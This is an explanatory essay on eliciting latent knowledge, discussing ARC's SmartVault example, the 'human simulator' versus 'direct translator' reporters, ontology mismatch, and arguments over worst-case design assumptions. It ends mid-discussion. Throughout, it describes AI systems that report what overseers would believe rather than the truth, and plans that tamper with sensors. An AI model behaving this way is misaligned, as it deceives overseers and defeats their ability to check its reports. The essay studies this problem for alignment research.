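# Whether worst-case alien ontologies are a reasonable design assumption for eliciting latent knowledge

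## What is being assumed, and in which problem?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the standard form of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on alignment theory. In its announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

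"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate this with the planet Neptune. Before September 1846, astronomers could only infer its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. That month, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. An AI system may similarly have an instrument its developers lack, or it may draw better conclusions from the same data, like a drone that makes out the shape of a building from laser measurements that a person watching the same feed can't interpret.

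ARC wants a training method that yields honest reports no matter how strangely the system represents the world. Some researchers consider this requirement prudent, while others consider it unrealistic. Most of the issues in dispute already appear in the toy example ARC used to pose the problem.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (moving parts that a controller can operate). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators to stop a clever thief, so the owner trains an AI system to do it. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the forecast clips, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.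 A search procedure then goes through possible action sequences and picks the one whose forecast the rating model scores highest.

Nothing in this loop refers to the diamond itself. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, gets the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) has a cruder version in which the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The vault's AI might be able to stop him, but its training rewarded reassuring pictures, which the photograph provides.

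Christiano and colleagues think it sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't want to depend on this, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any set of sensors, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against his own security system is in an unstable position. They would rather ask the system what happened. If a plan works by tampering, and the predictor correctly forecasts the resulting image, then something in the predictor's computation must reflect the tampering, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about it. They don't formally define knowledge, and rely on cases where nobody would seriously dispute the word.

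To get at this knowledge, the proposal adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, the owner rejects the plan without needing to understand how the trick worked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" only requires a method to answer questions correctly when the answer is unambiguous. A thief who quickly swaps a diamond and runs off with the original has clearly stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it is harder to say what happened, and a method may get that case wrong without counting as a failure. So the worst case covers whatever the predictor may look like inside, but not every question people might ask.

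### Two descriptions of one room

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of variables and concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. To compare two ontologies, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. Inference means using the net to calculate the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the values of the observed ones.

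Suppose the predictor has one variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, and its value is whatever occupies that position. The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The human's variable appears nowhere in the predictor's net, but a short rule can recover it by searching the positions for the diamond and choosing the value that covers its coordinates. If the diamond's coordinates fall within the pack, the answer is "inside a robber's pack", whatever the camera shows.

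A predictor can use a different vocabulary from ours that is still easy to translate. Ontology mismatch is the case where human concepts do not correspond simply to the variables the predictor uses. The rule for translating between them might be enormously long, or people might not recognise it as the right one when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues consider several kinds of mismatch, and they worry most about variables so tangled that people would not recognise them as abstractions at all.

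They want the reporter to be the direct translator, which applies rules of this sort to everything the predictor has inferred. If *s* is the state of the world that the predictor infers, and *c* is the function that translates the predictor's variables into the human's, then the direct translator answers every question from *c(s)*.

They fear the human simulator, a reporter that takes only the opening clip *v₁*, the actions *a* and the forecast clip *v₂* from the predictor and infers what a person would believe after seeing them. It answers from that belief, written *H(v₁, a, v₂)*, and ignores whatever else the predictor has inferred about the room. When tampering leaves no trace on the clip, *c(s)* places the diamond in the thief's pack, while *H* places it on its pedestal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the two names to frame the problem.

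These reporters are hard to tell apart in training because the labels come from people who watched the clips, and so from *H*. When the labellers answer a question correctly, the human simulator gives their answer, and so does the direct translator, provided the predictor knows it. The two reporters therefore have equal loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When the labellers make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and the translator is penalized for answering correctly. Careful labelling can remove that disadvantage, but it cannot give the translator a lower loss than the simulator.

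Friedl and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They consider agents that choose optimally under every shift in their circumstances, and training strategies that do not favour any of these agents over another if both do well in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it, such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent that does well in training simulates the evaluator. Because the theorem covers only these strategies, it does not rule out methods that look at more than behaviour.

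The theorem explicitly assumes that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. This assumption is the most useful part of the theorem for the question of alien ontologies, because it means that the ambiguity between honesty and simulation exists even when ontologies match perfectly. A mismatch adds to the difficulty by removing possible ways to resolve the ambiguity. It may also create a more basic problem, since Friedl and colleagues wonder what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues similarly admit in a footnote that they have no precise specification of *c* and no general reason to expect that it exists, so they work with examples in which the right translation is clear.

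### The builder, the breaker and the budget

ARC's research method is a game between a builder, who proposes ways of training the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a situation where the proposal fails. The builder first suggests training on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated to follow. The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder then names the reporter that training should find in that case (the direct translator), and the breaker describes a bad one that training might find instead (the human simulator).

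The builder can still contest the scenario, either by pressing for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would favour the good reporter after all. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another method. The game ends when nobody can find a counterexample despite trying hard, or when one test case has beaten every method anyone can think of and people begin to doubt that the problem has a solution.

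The breaker does not have to show that a test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets even though they expect real predictors to be messy mixtures of heuristics, learned shortcuts and several kinds of reasoning. They argue that a Bayes net predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a proper method must cope with it. The worst-case assumption here is that a method must work for every predictor ontology that the builder cannot show to be implausible. This is slightly milder than requiring it to work for every ontology, because the builder may argue that a scenario could not really arise.

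The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept its worst-case approach after giving up most of the particular methods in the 2021 report. In a later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it explains that when a method's success depends on an unknown empirical fact, such as how advanced systems generalise, it tries to assume the worst instead of extrapolating from present systems. ARC acknowledges on its website that researchers who work this way may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. However, they can work faster because they can consider many ideas on paper. Astral Codex Ten warns readers that many of ARC's objections will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and notes that ARC admits this.

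ARC also requires the builder's solution to be competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that a developer would train without any safety method. Training must take only a little more computation, the finished model must run in similar time, and it must do about as well at its original task when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to deploy the risky system, and an uncompetitive method would leave that incentive in place. Without the competitiveness requirement, the builder could also propose that humanity study the world until it understands everything the predictor does.

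### How the labels run out

If ordinary labels cannot separate the two reporters, the builder's natural reply is to find better labels. Christiano and colleagues try three richer sources.

One proposal is to have a human operator run the vault, deliberately try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose a person could find a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training moves away from it. But training does not rule out a bad reporter that imitates a person who checks all hundred flaws, because it matches the operator's labels wherever the direct translator does. That reporter would still miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through some property of transistors that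 no human knows about, because the human's net lacks the concept.

So the builder tries to extend the human's net with AI assistants that do research and explain what they find. Christiano and colleagues assume that techniques like debate and iterated amplification, which aim to break a hard task into pieces that a person can judge, work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies that training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor itself. The bad reporter that survives this strategy imitates a human who is as well informed as the available computation allows.

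The remaining option is to skip the explanations. In imitative generalization, a speculative technique, an optimiser searches directly for the change to the human's net that would let people predict best, with no more computation than the benchmark needed. With luck, the change adds transistor physics and leaves the variables for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The breaker's objection is ontology mismatch. In the worst case, the best-predicting net lacks the familiar variables, or it keeps them but changes what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. Someone who adopted this net could predict the video very well but still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room, so they could only provide labels about the video.

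The argument requires a strange ontology only at this last step. The earlier steps require only a predictor that knows more than people do, or that learned what it knows more efficiently than people could, and few would deny that either is possible. Someone who thinks capable networks will keep recognisable concepts of diamonds and robbers could accept every earlier counterexample and still hope that imitative generalization would supply the missing labels, if its technical problems can be solved.

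Christiano and colleagues do not regard the last counterexample as final. They compare the situation to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe, along with a renderer that lets us watch ourselves. Working out how the program relates to ordinary life might take far less time than discovering the program, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But they want a procedure that identifies the correct correspondence for any neural net the breaker might supply. They call this subproblem ontology identification, and were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. With no better labels to try, they turn to penalties on the reporter's size, speed or structure that might favour the direct translator, and find counterexamples to those too.

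### The disputed demand

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It starts with random weights, measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error. It then repeats the measurement and adjustment many times. Because the error depends on the network's outputs, two networks with very different internal workings can score equally well, although SGD may reach one much more easily than the other.

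Christiano and colleagues define worst-case ELK as finding a training strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". This is hard because the builder must commit to a method first, and the method must then work with any predictor SGD might return. A weaker requirement would be that the method work only with the predictors SGD does return, given the data and network designs that developers use.

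ARC argues for the stronger demand because a method that works on human-level systems may fail soon after systems surpass us, leaving too little time to find another. This is one of several arguments from prudence. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on when worst-case assumptions are appropriate, warns that people often conflate distinct reasons for making them, so two researchers who both call the demand prudent may have different reasons.

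People who expect alignment to work out in practice reach the opposite verdict. According to Christiano and colleagues, some of these optimists seem to assume that ELK will be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, and that the mismatch counterexample "will never really come up". If they are right, the breaker's last move defeats imitative generalization with a predictor that nobody will ever train, and ARC's rules reject methods that would have been good enough. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues call optimistic stories about the familiarity of AI cognition plausible, but say they don't think they know enough to be confident in them.

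## How strange may the predictor's ontology be under this assumption?

ARC and the optimists may be picturing different predictors. An alien ontology could track atoms where people track objects, or it could work in a way nobody could put into words. A method might handle the first kind and still fail on the second. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. They don't assign probabilities to them, but they say which one they doubt and which one worries them.

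### Physics, sociology and mess

The standard illustration is a predictor with a deeper physics than ours. For example, people think in terms of rigid bodies and ordinary fluids while the predictor uses atoms and empty space, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the predictor uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues like this picture as a source of simple examples, but they don't think it very likely.

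Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that this mismatch would also be easier to handle than most. Their argument against better labels relied on gradient descent learning some things more efficiently than scientists could, even with AI help. But scientists who adopt a deeper theory keep track of how its entities make up the old ones, so in this case science might be more efficient. The translation might also be simple enough that penalizing the reporter's size or running time would select it. So showing that no network will ever model a room as vibrating strings would refute a case they already doubted.

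The predictor's concepts can also be higher-level than ours. Suppose a predictor makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. Those principles would still have consequences for individuals, and the predictor could forecast quite well what each person will say. But the connection between the principles and one person's beliefs might be so indirect that training produces the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

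Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are tangled and neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. They sketch a few possibilities in another footnote. The predictor's rules about how to think might be inseparable from its beliefs about the world. It might have a second way of looking at familiar structures, or it might reason directly about tangled correlations that capture real regularities but have no hierarchy. Their main concern is models that reflect reality well but that we lack the language to discuss.

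*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* offers modest evidence that the predictor's ontology could be messy. In the large language models of 2021, researchers could recognise some structures and computations but not many others. The paper considers it possible that these models mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't yet found in them. It also considers it possible that some of the processing is quite alien and has no short explanation, and that models will become harder to understand as they surpass human ability. It calls the optimistic stories plausible but suggests they may lack imagination.

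An AI's messiness might at least delay the point at which a method fails. Christiano and colleagues offer a caricature in which a method works on any Bayes net with up to a billion parameters. The same method might work on a realistic, messy AI with up to a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to any single model of the world. Christiano and colleagues don't expect messiness to make an honest reporter easier to train.

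### What the breaker may and may not assume

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest that ARC held soon after the report, gives the fullest list of the difficulties a method has to handle. The mismatch between the predictor's ontology and the human's may be "arbitrarily severe", so a specification of the direct translator can be very complex. The predictor's net may be arbitrarily large, and a single human variable may depend on a constant fraction of it, so each translated answer can require an arbitrarily large amount of computation. The same net may still have a shorter description than the human's, just as a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation. Inference in the human's net, by contrast, takes little computation, which helps the human simulator. Tampering may leave no evidence that any later action could reveal, and it may not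 recognisably resemble the tampering people know how to detect.

Contestants had to handle all of these properties at once, or argue that some are impossible or contradict each other. The Alignment Research Center granted that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". One of the properties has a known limit. Christiano and colleagues describe a translation that grows longer as more layers of physics separate the predictor from us, from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields. They concede that this growth must end because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect other kinds of mismatch to lengthen the translation too.

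The contest rules also make two assumptions that favour the builder: both nets reflect the same underlying reality, so a direct translation exists, and people could eventually understand what the predictor has learned, given enough time or AI help. A reader of the rules asked whether any of ARC's training strategies work perfectly when the model does have a concept of the diamond being in the room. The reply was that ontology mismatch does not refer to an AI that lacks a concept, because ARC always supposes there is a correct translation that the AI could find fairly easily with the right incentive. An AI that modelled the world as strings in a four-dimensional manifold would still be modelling a world with tables and apples in it. The translation may still take a great deal of computation by human standards, because training will pass over even a feasible translation if the human simulator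 takes less. The worst-case assumption therefore allows translation to take an extreme amount of computation, but still requires that a translation exist.

The breaker must also establish three things about the reporter's bad answer. First, the model has to understand the question. It does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their words mean. Second, the answer has to be unambiguously wrong. This usually requires a question about something concrete and a situation that is a central example of it. Third, the model has to know the correct answer, which is clearest when it correctly forecasts the observable consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

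In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give tighter conditions for knowing better, which they offer as strong evidence rather than a definition. Let *Z* be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The conditions are that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with *Z*, that the model achieves a lower loss because of that correlation, and that *Z* has observable effects that people roughly understand.

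These conditions exclude any ontology in which the question has no answer. If nothing in a predictor's computation varied with the diamond's location, the predictor would have no latent knowledge of that location, and a wrong answer would not count against the method. The sociological predictor is close to this boundary because it may never compute what a particular person believes. It is a valid test case only because its principles imply something about that person and its forecasts of what the person says depend on that implication.

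The human's concept can also be the defective one. For example, a predictor might attribute flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept this as a compelling counterexample, because the human theory isn't rich enough to make clear statements. They still think that if ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the reporter should ideally say that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern the overseers use the word for. If a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say that miasma was not the cause.

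A question about a chair can still have a clear answer when the predictor's ontology is very foreign. Suppose the predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields, in which no single object persists, and a person asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. Her belief that it is the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05, and the reporter should say yes if that explanation is right. If someone secretly swapped in a lookalike at 7:05, the chairs match because somebody chose a good replacement, and saying that nothing had happened would be unambiguously wrong.

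The reporter has to correctly describe the parts of a causal story that people already have a model of, and it may treat everything else as noise. If Bob picks the number 7 at random and invisible machines in his neurons influenced the choice, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers the capital of France, they would not accept "he learned it in school" as the reason he names Paris.

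### A predictor that sees only cells

Christiano and colleagues build an example in John Conway's Game of Life to show that the problem remains when stated precisely. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

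The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, not the individual cells. From these counts they have built a theory of objects. An A has size 4 and stays still. A B has size 3 and moves back and forth. A D has size 5 and travels diagonally, and an E has size 13 and travels straight. When two objects collide, they turn into something the people call "Active", which grows and shrinks at random. It sometimes decays into an A, a B or a C, or throws off a D. "Active" and a second catch-all, "Stable", cover whatever they can't explain. The theory lets them correctly predict, for instance, that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) by step 34.

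The predictor has learned Conway's rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the whole grid, deletes the histories that conflict with the observed counts, and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. It then forecasts future counts from the remaining histories. No variable in this procedure stands for an A or a D.

Even so, the correct translation is clear, because each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that object *o* is at location *l* at time *t*. Let *p(w)* be the probability that the predictor gives to history *w* after seeing the counts. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for *o* and adds up the probability of every history that contains it in the right place:

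*P(o, l, t)* = sum of *p(w)* over all histories *w* in which the pattern for *o* is at *l* at time *t*

The human simulator takes each history, works out the counts that people would see in it, and asks what they would then believe. If *H(o, l, t | w)* is the probability they would assign to the object after seeing those counts, the simulator reports:

*P(o, l, t)* = sum of *p(w)* × *H(o, l, t | w)* over all histories *w*

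The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers whenever two arrangements of cells produce the same counts. Suppose an A is a solid two-by-two square. Four live cells above, below, left and right of an empty centre also never change under Conway's rules, and they also give a steady count of four. A person watching the counts could not tell this arrangement from an A. The human simulator would report what that person believes, while the direct translator would report that there is no A.

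Christiano and colleagues then enlarge the objects. The direct translator has to store each pattern cell by cell and check for every cell, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. A person's theory grows more slowly, because an object of a million cells still has one size and one speed. (For running time, this assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects grow.) With large enough objects, the human simulator is both shorter and faster than the direct translator, so a penalty on length or running time selects the wrong reporter. The predictor's ontology is alien here even though its laws are simpler than the human theory.

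The example shows that the breaker's scenario is coherent, but it shows less about whether it is likely. It belongs to the deeper-physics kind, which Christiano and colleagues consider improbable and relatively easy to translate. They work out no comparable example of the messy kind. They also admit a complication with predictors that combine simple laws and a vast state. To predict our world well, a predictor needs to know which starting conditions are probable as well as how atoms behave, and its knowledge of starting conditions can't be simple, because it includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology. They doubt that this rescues the penalties but call the question unsettled. If a method solved every case as clear as this one, they would look for cases where even the right translation was unclear.

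### Which predictors count?

People who argue about the worst case may have any of three requirements in mind. A method might have to work for every computable predictor, meaning any program that forecasts well. It might have to work for every predictor with a plausible training story, meaning an account nobody can fault of how training could have produced it. Or it might only have to work for predictors likely to result from training on human data, such as text people wrote.

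Christiano and colleagues sometimes sound as if they want the broadest of these. For instance, they defended the Bayes net test case on the grounds that it is possible, however unlikely. ARC also tries not to rely on the peculiarities of gradient descent, the search procedure developers actually use, because it prefers methods that would work with other procedures too. But the builder may always argue that a scenario is implausible, and Christiano and colleagues exclude some scenarios themselves. They ignore a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Such a reporter is computable, but they expect ordinary safeguards against overfitting to eliminate it.

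Paul Christiano, the first of the report's three authors, had explained what he meant by plausible when he described his research method to other researchers. One commenter tried to place the method on a scale with five grades of caution:

1. Naive alignment, which is satisfied by a story about how a scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment, which looks hard for ways the scheme could fail and stops when failure no longer seems the most likely outcome.
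3. Worst-case alignment, which stops only when nobody can think of a plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia, which stops only when nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure.
5. Security mindset, which also demands a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter put Christiano's method in the third of the grades and asked what counted as plausible, since a loose standard would turn the method into ordinary paranoia and a strict one into typical-case alignment. Christiano replied that he didn't see much difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, and saw no need for a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He said security mindset seemed a more distant stopping point, and he expected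 to shift from theory to experiments along the way. He told someone else that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

Another commenter thought the bar might be too low to exclude anything. However carefully people design a training method, they will fail to consider some circumstance. The model may have learned a rule that works everywhere except in that circumstance, which then arises and causes a disaster. This outline is consistent with what we know about the world, and it applies to every method.

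Christiano agreed that he starts from outlines like that, but said he then tries to make them concrete. He asks what sort of model the training produced, how it reasons, and why that reasoning leads to disaster. He also tries to refute the story by finding a different model that would do better in training, or that training would find more easily. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after a limited number of these attempts he accepts the story as plausible enough. The commenter replied that he could not reproduce the intuition and discretion this took.

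At least one of Christiano's own stories failed the test at first. Its predictor simulated the world atom by atom, which he found inconsistent because the computer would have to simulate itself. He replaced it with a predictor that takes some shortcuts but still uses a model that is lower-level than ours, or just simpler and stranger, and he could find no contradiction in that version. When a story conflicts with something he is willing to assume about the world, he may adopt the assumption explicitly and discard every story that violates it.

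ARC therefore demands that a method work for every predictor with a plausible training story, and it is permissive about what counts as plausible. The burden of proof falls heavily on the builder. Christiano and colleagues would let a builder argue, for example, that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. But they don't see how the builder could refute a breaker who answers "no" each time someone proposes a way for people to learn the missing fact. They say they are open to "weird" counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. The demand also depends on human ingenuity, because a counterexample might exist that nobody has thought of.

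Some common objections apply only if a method must handle every computable predictor. One could write a program that forecasts well but scrambles its intermediate results so thoroughly that no practical reporter could read them. No method would work on this program, so ARC's demand would be impossible to meet if it covered such cases. But a builder can apply Christiano's test to the program. A predictor without the scrambling would forecast just as well with less computation, so training should find it first, and the breaker would have to explain why it didn't. The complaint that any algorithm must fail under some conditions is weaker for the same reason, since a method only has to handle conditions for which the breaker can give such an explanation.

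ARC's argument for the worst-case assumption requires only one bizarre predictor that nobody can rule out, so it does not depend on what most predictors are like. Most possible programs may well represent the world in ways we would find bizarre, but that is little evidence about the programs training finds. In a related dispute about whether AI systems will resist correction, a commenter observed that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet anyone who bets against newly finished bridges will lose money. Rejecting the inference from possible programs to trained ones therefore does not answer ARC's argument.

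The objection that training on human data will produce human concepts does bear on ARC's demand. Its strength depends partly on the data. A language model learns from sentences that people composed using their own concepts, while the SmartVault's predictor learns from camera footage. The objection's strength also depends on what the evidence can rule out. Suppose researchers found that every network so far stores the positions of objects in a form that a short rule can read. That might satisfy someone who only cares about likely predictors, but a builder playing by ARC's rules would still need a reason to think that more capable predictors will keep that form, because the breaker's story is about a predictor that no longer uses it.

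## Why design for a case that may be unlikely?

The Alignment Research Center doesn't claim that alien ontologies are likely, so its demand needs some other justification. Christiano and colleagues mostly rely on the fear of a failure that comes without warning. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A method may depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, and may fail very quickly once they can.
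2. Until that happens, researchers may find the failure hard to study and get no clear sign that it is coming. Afterwards, they may not have time to develop another method.
3. Therefore, researchers should look now for a method that works however far developers scale up their models, and whatever those models learn.

The argument applies to ontologies if a predictor uses our concepts of diamonds and doors at human level and later replaces them with concepts that forecast better. The resulting failure could be especially hard to notice, because a reporter that can no longer interpret the predictor's concepts can still give the answers a person would expect, as the human simulator does. Its answers may therefore look normal long after they stop being true.

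The conclusion is broader than the premises, though. They justify preparing for the ontologies that further scaling might produce. That range includes every ontology nobody can rule out only if we remain too ignorant to narrow it. Someone could share ARC's fear and still design for fewer possibilities if they had good evidence about how concepts change with scale, or a reliable test for when a reporter no longer tracks what the model knows.

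Other arguments for assuming the worst don't depend on a lack of warning. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in December 2021, shortly after noticing that he had been confusing two of them himself. He lists six reasons. Applied to ontologies, they come out roughly like this:

| Reason | Premise | Conclusion about ontologies |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Something is searching for the cases where your method fails | Expect the failing case even if it is rare |
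| A mostly bad space | Most of the results a neutral process could return are bad | Expect an alien ontology, because most of those within reach are alien |
| Generality | A solution to a pessimistic case also works in easier cases | Assume an alien ontology so that the method covers familiar ones too |
| Marginal impact | Extra work helps most where success is in doubt | Study alien ontologies if you expect to succeed with familiar ones |
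| Many small risks | Many unlikely failures can add up to a likely one | Guard against each strange ontology, however improbable |
| The planning fallacy | People are too optimistic about their projects | Expect more trouble from ontologies than your best guess suggests |

Mary Phuong, who commented on Shlegeris's draft, suggests separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the worlds where they do. The arguments about the adversary and the mostly bad space are reasons to expect trouble, while those about generality and marginal impact are reasons to work on a case that may never arise. Evidence that alien ontologies are rare would therefore weaken some of these arguments but not others.

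### Bad luck and adversaries

Shlegeris had been confusing the problem of facing an adversary with the problem of searching a space of mostly bad options. A misaligned AI looks for whatever strategy its overseers failed to block, so blocking most of its strategies achieves little. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't optimize for harm. Some rare models may pass training and then cause a disaster, but "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half the policies that training might find were aligned, he says, we would have a 50% chance of surviving.

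The worst case may be unlikely, which is a serious objection to ARC's rules. Gradient descent favours predictors that forecast well, and in ARC's basic set-up the predictor's loss doesn't depend on whether a reporter can read it, so nothing pushes training towards the particular ontology that would defeat the method. Suppose a method works on 99 of every 100 predictors that training might return. A developer who trains one predictor then runs a 1% risk of failure. A breaker who describes the hundredth predictor doesn't raise that risk, but the builder still loses the game. If the objection is right, researchers could spend years on that last 1% while neglecting more common failures.

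Quintin Pope (2023) makes a similar argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which responds to a prominent alignment theorist who thinks advanced AI is almost certain to end humanity. Pope observes that a computer security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. He argues that an alignment technique that produces good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't adapt afterwards to defeat it. Pope is discussing how to give a system good values, but his reasoning also applies to reading what a system knows.

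If twenty developers each ran an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. But the risks probably wouldn't be independent, because similar data and network designs would tend to produce similar ontologies, so the developers would mostly fail together or not at all. This correlation would also weaken a remedy Pope proposes for the last 1%, training several models and having them check one another.

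If strange concepts forecast better than ours, gradient descent will favour them even if they make a reporter harder to train, and so will a developer who trains several models and keeps the best. The relevant frequency is therefore that of strange concepts among models good enough to deploy, which could be 1% today and much higher in a later generation. ARC fears a sudden failure partly because this frequency may change.

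The argument from a mostly bad space also depends on that frequency. Shlegeris's example is a claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more ways for training to reach a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. A similar claim about ontologies would be that most of the predictors that training could produce have alien ontologies. Christiano and colleagues don't make this claim, and Pope argues nearly the opposite, that human text and similar learning methods confine future systems to a small region near our own minds. Evidence from trained networks could settle this question in a way that a hypothetical counterexample can't.

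### The search over plans

The SmartVault's search for plans acts somewhat like an adversary, though it has no intent to deceive. Once the owner adds a reporter, a plan scores well if the forecast clip looks good and the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe. The search keeps whichever plan scores best, and a plan for which the reporter's answer is wrong may be easier to find than one that protects the diamond.

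Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 fools the reporter, and that these plans score higher than all the others. If the owner picked a plan at random, the chance of being fooled would be 1 in 10,000. A search over a million plans meets about 100 of the bad ones and picks one of them. The chance that a search over *N* plans meets at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*:

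| Plans searched | Expected number that fool the reporter | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the bad plans score best. If 10,000 honest plans shared the top score with those 100 and the search chose among them at random, it would pick a bad one only about 1% of the time.

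Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a training run produces a predictor whose ontology the reporter can't handle. Searching more plans does not change that 1%, because the predictor is fixed before the search begins. Let *q* be the chance of getting such a predictor, and *f* the fraction of plans that fool the reporter if it happens. If the reporter makes no mistakes with other predictors, and the plans that fool it score best, the chance that the search picks one is:

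*q* × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*]

With *q* at 1% and *f* at 1 in 10,000, a single random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the reporter. Searching a million plans raises the chance of finding one that does to one in a hundred. More searching can't raise it further, because the chance can't exceed *q*.

Because the search selects plans for their high scores, the reporter must be right about those plans, including ones no person would have thought of. This is a reason to require that the reporter handle worst-case plans for whichever predictor the developer has, but not that it work for every predictor the developer might have had.

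The two demands differ less if a predictor mixes familiar and alien concepts. It might represent diamonds and doors much as we do but have no concept we would recognise for some behaviour of transistors. A plan picked at random would rarely depend on that behaviour, but a search will find a plan that does if that plan scores well. Someone would therefore have to show that a reporter can read the concepts a search could exploit, not just most of the network's concepts.

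A developer could also avoid the problem by never choosing incomprehensible plans based on their forecast results. Christiano and colleagues mention this option but worry that searching for plans by their forecast results may be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to do it despite the risk.

### Effort on a logistic curve

Shlegeris's argument from marginal impact concerns where to work, and it comes with a simple model. Let *a* be the amount of progress people have made on alignment and *d* the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic function of the difference:

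*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope, the rate at which progress raises the chance of success *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. An extra 0.1 units of progress would therefore add about 2.5 percentage points in the middle of the curve and about 0.1 points at either end.

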